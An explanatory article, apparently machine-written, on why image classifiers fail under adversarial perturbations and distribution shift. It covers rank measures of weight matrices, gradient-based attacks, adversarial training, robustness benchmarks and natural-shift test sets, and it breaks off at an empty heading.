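# Adversarial examples and distribution shift: why trained networks fail, and what their weights reveal

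## What are these failures, and what would count as explaining them?

Adversarial examples and distribution shift are two sources of error in machine-learning models that otherwise perform well. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model give a wrong answer. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on, as when a hospital uses a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A high test score gives them little protection against these errors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). One of their handwritten-digit classifiers misclassified only 1.64% of test images, but changes averaging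 about 6% of the brightness range reduced its accuracy on its training images to zero.

A classifier of this kind is a function built in layers. Its input is a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$; a 28-by-28 grey picture of a digit supplies 784 of them, one per pixel. The first layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on up to the last, which yields a score for each class. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe every layer by the same short equation, which in slightly different notation is

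$$\mathbf{h}_i=\varphi(W_i\,\mathbf{h}_{i-1}),\qquad \mathbf{h}_0=\mathbf{x}.$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of numbers that the layer passes on. The lists passed between layers are called activations, or hidden representations. The last list holds the scores, and the network's answer, $f(\mathbf{x})$, is the class with the highest score. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, are also linear maps, so they have matrices too, which are large and have many repeated entries. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the usual measure of success is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source.

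### Three failures

To find an adversarial example for an image $\mathbf{x}$, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong class $l$ and looked for the smallest change $\mathbf{r}$ that produces it:

$$\text{minimise } \|\mathbf{r}\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r})=l,\quad \mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}\in[0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. Solving the problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so they used a numerical optimiser to find approximate solutions. They applied the method to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and turned a varied set of correctly recognised photographs into pictures that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

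Choosing the direction of a change deliberately matters more than the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to digits, with a standard deviation of 1, until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. When an optimiser chose the distortion, the classifier got none right at a distortion of about 0.06. Any claim about robustness therefore has to state a size limit and an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. Someone may always find a stronger attack, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

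A natural adversarial example is an unaltered real input that somebody selected because networks get it wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them from photo-sharing and nature-observation websites into a test set named ImageNet-A, after ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which most image classifiers train. Classifiers labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the photograph. The researchers selected the photographs using two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Graduate students then checked that each remaining picture was clear and showed a single class. The researchers estimated that these students could label about 90%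 of the final set correctly. A different network of the time, which had played no part in the filtering, classified about 2% correctly. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that 801 of 962 models still scored below 30% on the set, but that accuracy rose steeply among the models that scored above 80% on ImageNet itself.

The word "adversarial" in that name refers to how the images were chosen. Nobody has altered the pixels, so there is no original image from which to measure a distance.

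Distribution shift is a difference between whole collections of data. Training inputs and labels come from a distribution $P^{\text{train}}$, and later ones come from a different distribution $P^{\text{test}}$. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat each distribution as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, cameras or countries. The test data may come from domains absent in training, or from the same domains in other proportions. In their hospital dataset, the task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set holds 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the shifted test set holds 85,054 patches from ten slides at another. A standard network scored 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3%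 at the new one. This 22.9-point difference is the out-of-distribution (OOD) gap. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the variation comes mainly from differences in how laboratories stain their slides.

That number may not measure the effect of the shift alone, because a gap between two test sets also includes any difference in how hard they are. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, where densely packed wheat heads are harder to count, even for a model trained on nothing else. Holding the test set fixed and changing only the training data avoids this problem, but it requires plenty of labelled examples from the new place. For the hospitals, they reported only the gap between test sets. The 93.2% also comes from patches cut from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which probably raises it, and results varied by five or six points between repeated training runs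 in either condition.

The three failures overlap. For example, selecting hard photographs for ImageNet-A also produced a distribution shift. Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard statistical distance between image collections and got about 50 between ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with about 1 between two ordinary ImageNet sets.

### Singular values and the several meanings of "rank"

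If the causes of these failures lie in the weights, one needs a way to describe a weight matrix that is shorter than a list of its entries. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition. Any matrix, whatever its shape, factors as

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad W\mathbf{v}_i=\sigma_i\mathbf{u}_i .$$

The columns $\mathbf{v}_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns $\mathbf{u}_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and $\Sigma$ has the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots\ge 0$ on its diagonal. The matrix maps an input along $\mathbf{v}_i$ to an output along $\mathbf{u}_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. It maps the sphere of inputs of length one to an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum.

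Several quantities summarize the spectrum. The spectral norm $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Stable rank is $\|W\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$. Langenberg and colleagues define effective rank as $\|W\|_*/\|W\|_F$. In 2007, Roy and Vetterli proposed a different quantity with the same name, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, the exponential of the entropy, where $p_i$ is each singular value divided by the sum of them all. Below, "effective rank" means the ratio of norms unless qualified.

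Three small spectra show how far the measures part ways.

| Measure | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | (5, 5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank (nuclear / Frobenius) | 1.28 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.21 | 4 | 2 |
| Condition number | 10 | 1 | 1 |

For the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1), the squares sum to 103, so the stable rank is 103/100 and the effective rank is 13/√103. The matrix has rank 4 because it sends no direction to zero, but it stretches one direction ten times as much as the others. For (5, 5, 5, 5), the sum is 20 and the Frobenius norm is 10, so the effective rank is 2 even though the matrix stretches all four directions equally. The ratio of norms is at most the square root of the rank. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) presents a family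 of effective ranks, including the entropy-based one, that all equal the true rank when the non-zero singular values are equal. Langenberg's ratio has that property only when squared.

The measures disagree on ordering as well as scale. (10, 1, 1, 1) has lower rank than (5, 5, 0, 0) by stable rank and the ratio of norms, but higher rank by rank proper and the entropy. Two papers could therefore measure the same pair of networks, each report the "effective rank", and disagree about which network has the lower rank.

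Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, list seven effective ranks. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) uses "effective rank" for another ratio, the trace over the largest eigenvalue, which applies to a different kind of matrix and amounts to the stable rank of the underlying data. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites Roy and Vetterli when it introduces effective rank, then reports Langenberg's findings under the same name, although the two quantities can order networks differently. A claim that low rank helps or hurts is therefore ambiguous until the reader knows which quantity was computed.

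Exact rank is seldom that number, because a matrix of real-valued entries almost never has a singular value of exactly zero, and a tiny amount of noise is enough to restore full rank. Thibeault and colleagues saw this effect in 679 real networks of other kinds, such as brain wiring diagrams and food webs. The rank was often close to the maximum, while the stable rank was generally below a tenth of the maximum. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends stable rank over rank for numerical work because stable rank changes continuously with the matrix and lies between 1 and the rank.

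Every measure in the table except the spectral norm also ignores scale. Doubling all the weights doubles the spectral norm but leaves the ranks and the condition number unchanged. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes this property for the stable rank. A low rank of any sort describes how a matrix distributes its stretching among directions but does not limit the amount of stretching, so it cannot by itself guarantee that a small change in the input stays small.

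It can also be unclear which matrix a spectrum describes. The same formulas apply to the singular values of a matrix that stacks a layer's activations for many inputs, but the result then depends on the data as well as the weights. If $W$ scales all directions equally but every input lies on a single line through the origin, $W$ has full rank while the matrix of products $W\mathbf{x}$ has rank 1. The nonlinearity can also increase the rank. A weight matrix of rank 1 sends every input to a multiple of one vector $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ has entries of both signs and the nonlinearity replaces negative entries with zero, positive multiples keep only the positive entries of $\mathbf{u}$ and negative multiples keep only the negative ones, with their signs flipped, so the activations can span two dimensions.

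*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) measures the two separately. For each block of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it computes the entropy-based effective rank of the weights and that of the features, which are the activations averaged over the parts of each input. The feature rank is computed from a covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the squares of those of the centred activations. Squaring makes the largest values more dominant, which lowers the effective rank. For example, the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1) has an effective rank of 2.21, while its squares (100, 1, 1, 1) have one of 1.18. Weight and feature ranks computed this way are therefore not directly comparable, even though they share a formula.

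### From finding failures to explaining them

Anyone who has a trained network can read all its weights and compute every quantity above in moments. Yet researchers found all three failures through search, and none of them predicted the failures from the weights. An optimiser found the images that the network classified as ostriches. For the dragonfly class of ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and people picked 80 of those. The loss of accuracy at the new hospital appeared once someone had labelled slides from it.

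Szegedy and colleagues inspected individual hidden units by gathering the images that most strongly activated each one. These images had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. But images that most strongly activated a random combination of units had just as much in common, which casts doubt on whether single units are the right thing to examine. Judging the tools available in 2013, they concluded that looking at units had had "relatively little utility" beyond confirming intuitions, because it shows how a network behaves on the images it is given but not on slight variations of them, where adversarial examples are found.

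Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote that the cause had been a mystery and proposed that networks behave too much like linear functions. Five years later, Langenberg and colleagues reviewed that hypothesis and several others, including ones based on the position, flatness and curvature of the boundaries between classes, and concluded that they do not fully agree with one another. Four criteria seem reasonable for choosing among them. A good explanation predicts which inputs a network fails on, predicts which networks fail more, explains why failures transfer between networks, and identifies a cause that changes the failure when it is altered.

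Predicting which inputs fail means different things for different failures. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so a theory must predict the size and direction of the smallest change that will fool the network on a given image, not merely that such a change exists. For unaltered photographs, it must predict which ones the network will misclassify. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely on background, associating snow with shovels and wood with nails. This is plausible, but they arrived at it after viewing tens of thousands of pictures that had already passed or failed the filter. To meet the criterion, someone would have to use this explanation to predict errors on new pictures.

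Accuracy is a poor predictor of which networks fail more. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to make the network with 1.64% test error misclassify every image. A network of another design, with 1.9% error, took 0.086 to fool completely. A linear classifier trained under a heavy penalty on large weights had 20% error and took 0.14, so the least accurate classifier was the hardest to fool. Across the three linear classifiers, the distortion needed rose with the penalty, which hints that the size of the weights matters, though six small models cannot establish much more than that.

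*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines transfer as the observation that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. When Szegedy and colleagues gave images distorted to fool one digit-recognition network to a smaller one, the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused it no errors. Images distorted to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. These rates are modest, but chance would not produce them. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. With 784 pixels, the typical cosine between them is about 1/28. If the directions that fool two networks line up much better than that,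 something the networks share must be responsible, whether the data, the architecture or the training procedure. An account that treats each network's errors as accidents of its own training run therefore cannot explain transfer.

A theory should also account for the limits of transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which most perturbations made using one model transferred only to models of the same family, whereas their own unaltered photographs fooled every family they tested.

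The demand for a cause is the hardest to meet, because most interventions change several things at once. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs that are recomputed against it as it learns. Error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the improvement came from the choice of perturbation. But the weights also looked quite different after adversarial training, and the experiment does not show which of their new properties made the network harder to fool.

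Langenberg and colleagues observed that adversarial training lowers the effective rank of the weights and makes them sparser, meaning that more of them are close to zero. To isolate these properties, they imposed both directly, with penalties during ordinary training, and robustness improved. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) offers finer control, with a formula that brings a weight matrix to a chosen stable rank by rescaling its leading singular directions relative to the rest. Intervening on a named property is the right kind of evidence, although Langenberg and colleagues imposed low rank and sparsity together. Their penalised networks were also much less robust than the adversarially trained ones, and the researchers doubt that the two properties fully explain why adversarial training works.

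## How does a tiny perturbation change a network's answer?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues could produce adversarial examples but could only guess why they exist. Their optimiser minimised

$$c\,\|\mathbf r\|+\text{loss}_f(\mathbf x+\mathbf r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf x+\mathbf r\in[0,1]^n,$$

where the loss is low when the network favours the wrong class $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the price of distortion. They varied $c$ until the altered image just crossed into class $l$. This takes many runs of the optimiser for each image, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls it impractical. Their tentative explanation was that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely packed that one lies near almost every image, much as there are rational numbers near every real number. They also calculated how far each layer of AlexNet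 can stretch a change, which shows that large jumps are possible without showing that they happen.

### A sum of many small changes

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed something simpler. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x$. Adding a perturbation $\boldsymbol\eta$ changes the score by $\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\eta$. Suppose also that no single input may change by more than $\epsilon$, a limit written $\|\boldsymbol\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. The most damaging choice adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative:

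$$\boldsymbol\eta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\mathbf w),\qquad \mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The limit on each input stays the same as $n$ grows, but the effect on the score grows with $n$.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves by 8/255, the usual limit for this dataset, each input shifts the score by about 0.00031. If all the shifts push the same way, they add up to 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. For comparison, a uniform half-bright image would typically score about 0.28 in one direction or the other if the signs of the weights had nothing to do with the picture. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about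 0.017. The ratio of 0.96 to 0.017 is about 55, the square root of 3,072. This is why a classifier can still work under heavy random noise but fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

The calculation holds the size of the weights fixed. If the weights shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ when inputs are added, which keeps the effect of random changes constant, the largest possible effect still grows, but only in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

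A deep network is not a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to one, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, since these are easier to train. If so, the slope of the network's error at an image should already reveal a damaging direction. Their fast gradient sign method uses it in three steps:

1. Run the network on $\mathbf x$ and compute the loss $J(\theta,\mathbf x,y)$, the error measure used in training, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label.
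2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf x}J$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Backpropagation, the routine that supplies gradients during training, does this in one pass.
3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, $\mathbf x'=\mathbf x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf x}J)$, and clip any value that has left the valid range.

With $\epsilon$ at 0.007, the method made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a panda a gibbon. On a version of CIFAR-10 with rescaled pixel values, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of images after a step of 0.1 and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers. On handwritten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of images after a step of 0.25. That step is a quarter of the brightness range, which is a large change, but the digits are almost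 pure black and white, and people can still read them.

### How linear are networks near an image?

The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested rival explanations. If adversarial examples were quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of digits perturbed against the whole ensemble. A model that had learned to represent the digits themselves as well as their labels misclassified 97.5%. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern and is far from linear, did better. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The researchers could not train deep versions of this network well enough to be useful.

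*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A network whose nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes only at the borders. Images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, although under the strict linear account they should lie in the same one. A line in the adversarial direction also crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the account's basic assumption.

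It refutes the strict version but not a looser one, because a path can cross many borders and still be nearly straight if the slope changes little at each. Even the looser version holds only over a limited range. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the one-step attack produced an error of 63–69% on ImageNet for step sizes from 2 to 32 brightness levels. If the loss kept rising in a straight line, a step sixteen times as long should have caused far more errors.

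An experiment that changes the slope directly gives better support to the looser version. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trained an ImageNet classifier only on unaltered images, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The classifier reached about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, using 60% of the computation. At least on ImageNet, then, flattening the loss around ordinary images provides most of the benefit of adversarial training.

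### Perturbations that carry over

An explanation must also cover why distortions made to fool one network can fool another, even when the two share no training images. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then distorted test images just enough to fool the first network every time. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same distortions from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while its error with random noise of that size was still only 2.7%. The two networks are evidently vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions, although fooling the second takes a larger change.

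Different networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit made for the deep network, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Guessing among the nine wrong classes would give about 11%. The radial basis function network matched the deep network in 54.3% of such cases, also well above chance, although it is supposed to be a very different model. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce, but conceded that this does not explain every shared mistake.

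A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. The linear account predicts such patterns, since $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\mathbf w)$ does not depend on $\mathbf x$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Adding one pattern to all the 3s and subtracting it from all the 7s raised the error to 99%. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to the difference between the digits. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so a universal pattern can work only if the gradients at different images have much in common. Goodfellow and colleagues list among their general findings that perturbations carry over from one clean image to another, but they give no rate for deep networks.

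### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

Because the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent starts from a random perturbation $\boldsymbol\delta^0$ within the limit and repeats

$$\boldsymbol\delta^{t}=\text{proj}_{\mathcal S}\big(\boldsymbol\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf x} L(f_\theta(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta^{t-1}),y))\big).$$

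$f_\theta$ is the network's class scores, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection clips any entry that exceeds $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. In one comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a network's accuracy fell from 86.10% on clean images to 62.29% under the one-step attack and to a little over 50% under longer attacks.

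Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training loop. They stated the goal as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(\mathbf x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\boldsymbol\delta\in\mathcal S}L(f_\theta(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on one example. The outer minimum is the lowest average of this loss over the data distribution $\mathcal D$ that any choice of weights can achieve. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked images. This update might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that it does when the loss is continuously differentiable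 and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for most networks, so the practical evidence for the method is that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

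### Why defences kept failing

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Gradient attacks need a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without removing the errors. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs coarsely, most very small changes to an image leave the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero and the attack has no direction to follow, but misclassified images may be just as close to the original as before.

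This problem may have affected the adversarial training experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues. The trained network misclassified 17.9% of the examples that a one-step attack made for it, but 19.6% of those made for the old, undefended network. An attack designed for a network should fool it at least as often as one designed for another, so the 17.9% probably underestimated the trained network's weakness.

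AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made the test uniform by running four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, and a third searches for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when gradients are useless. *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures originally published for defences. On the leaderboard, three defences from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% now have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

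A fixed set of attacks can still miss errors that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. RobustBench accepts such adaptive attacks but does not require them, because they take a lot of work and nobody can standardise them, yet they have changed its ranking. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's activations, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 93.60%. An attack that replaced the suppression step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse. A defence based on differential equations, with 93.73% clean accuracy, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% robust accuracy when the attacker used adversarial examples made for the network it was built on.

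### Robust accuracy in 2026

The CIFAR results below are for changes of up to 8/255 per input. The leaderboard figures are from April 2026 and show the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best at the end of 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
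| Bartoldson and colleagues, leaderboard first | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Leaderboard first, a 2023 network | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported slightly better results from a transformer that does not appear on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, it was 82.45% and 44.07%. Much of the recent progress comes from data. In the same paper, a smaller transformer trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under a 40-step attack. When nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%.

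The robust networks in the table seem to lose little accuracy on clean images because the ordinary network beside them is an old design. The best ordinary networks get nearly every CIFAR-10 test image right. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore compares each of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

For ImageNet, researchers usually allow 4/255, half as much. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned web images and reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished briefly at full size with three steps. On a much smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation to a quarter, but lowered clean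 accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. They trained with captions instead of class labels. The network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, which was encoded by the fixed language component of CLIP, a model that links images and text.

Leaderboard entries are not independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) identified seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks in February 2025 as either one of two networks, a smaller version of one of those two, or a model built on one of them.

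Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far scale could go. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted exponents. $B'$ and $E'$ fall as the synthetic images become more realistic. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. They see a warning here for language models and vision-language models, which already cost so much to train that adversarial training may be out of reach. An extrapolation across nine orders of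 magnitude deserves caution, and it rests on a single family of architectures, which a transformer has since narrowly beaten.

They also showed people images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimated that human accuracy on all AutoAttack images is only about 90%, because the original label no longer fits the rest. The study was small, but the change is visible in the pictures, where an attacked horse may no longer look like a horse. An attack follows the network's gradient, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* observes that this gradient looks like noise in an ordinary network but resembles the image itself in a robust one. The more robust the network, the more a successful attack has to change what the picture shows, so the benchmark may be using the wrong label for about a tenth of the attacked images.

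## How do networks fail on natural data that nobody has tampered with?

A strong attack can change what a picture shows, which makes the test invalid. Unaltered photographs avoid this problem because people can check the label of the same image the network sees. However, two collections of photographs differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy does not reveal its cause. Each of the main test sets is designed to vary something different.

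### What each test set varies

ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 new test photographs designed to differ as little as possible from ImageNet's original test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Networks' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

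Chance cannot explain the drop, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is about one point. The evidence also counts against overfitting to the test set, a concern because researchers had tuned their networks on the same test images for years. Overfitting should have hurt the newer networks most, since they had gone through the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so a detail of how people clean a dataset can change accuracy by ten points. The true drop may be smaller, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2020 study of statistical bias in such replications, in which Engstrom and colleagues estimate it at below 3.6%.

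According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet's makers crowd-sourced its photographs and controlled how the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint varied. A network that relies on an object's usual setting can no longer use it to recognize the object.

ImageNet-C varies image quality by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. *RobustART* (2021) groups these corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The images are not strictly natural, since software alters them, but nobody chooses the changes to fool a particular network. Because the objects and labels stay the same, any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption.

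Besides the hospital slides, WILDS includes datasets such as FMoW and iWildCam. In FMoW, networks train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Their score is their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. In iWildCam, networks identify animals in photographs taken by automatic cameras. The test photographs come from cameras not used in training, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

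### What it means to select against one network

ImageNet-A is harder to interpret, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong. Suppose a network gets 90% of ordinary photographs right, and somebody keeps only the 10% it gets wrong. A second network of the same accuracy would still get about 90% of these right if its errors were independent of the first network's. If it made exactly the same errors, it would get none right. An unrelated network scored 2% on ImageNet-A in 2019, which is close to the second case. This score measures how far the networks of that time shared their hardest cases. Because the filter removed the easy photographs, it does not measure how often they fail in use.

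*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks and found a sharp bend in the ImageNet-A results at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter that test set. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% for 200 classes). Above that point, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy initially dropped less on test sets made without such a filter, but later networks were slow to close the gap. Filtering against one network therefore produces a test set that is very hard for that network's generation but not necessarily for the next.

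Hendrycks and colleagues' early scores on ImageNet-A are now out of date. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch got 2.17% of the images right, and a version three times as deep got 6.1%. Pretraining on about 14 million labelled images raised the ResNet-50 to 11.4%. Their best network, a transformer, reached 28.2%. By 2025, the leading networks were trained differently. *DINOv3* (2025) trains a network on unlabelled images and then fits only a linear classifier to ImageNet. The resulting network beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by 13 points on ObjectNet and had the best ImageNet-C results in its comparison, but another network, PE, did slightly better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

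### Accuracy on the line

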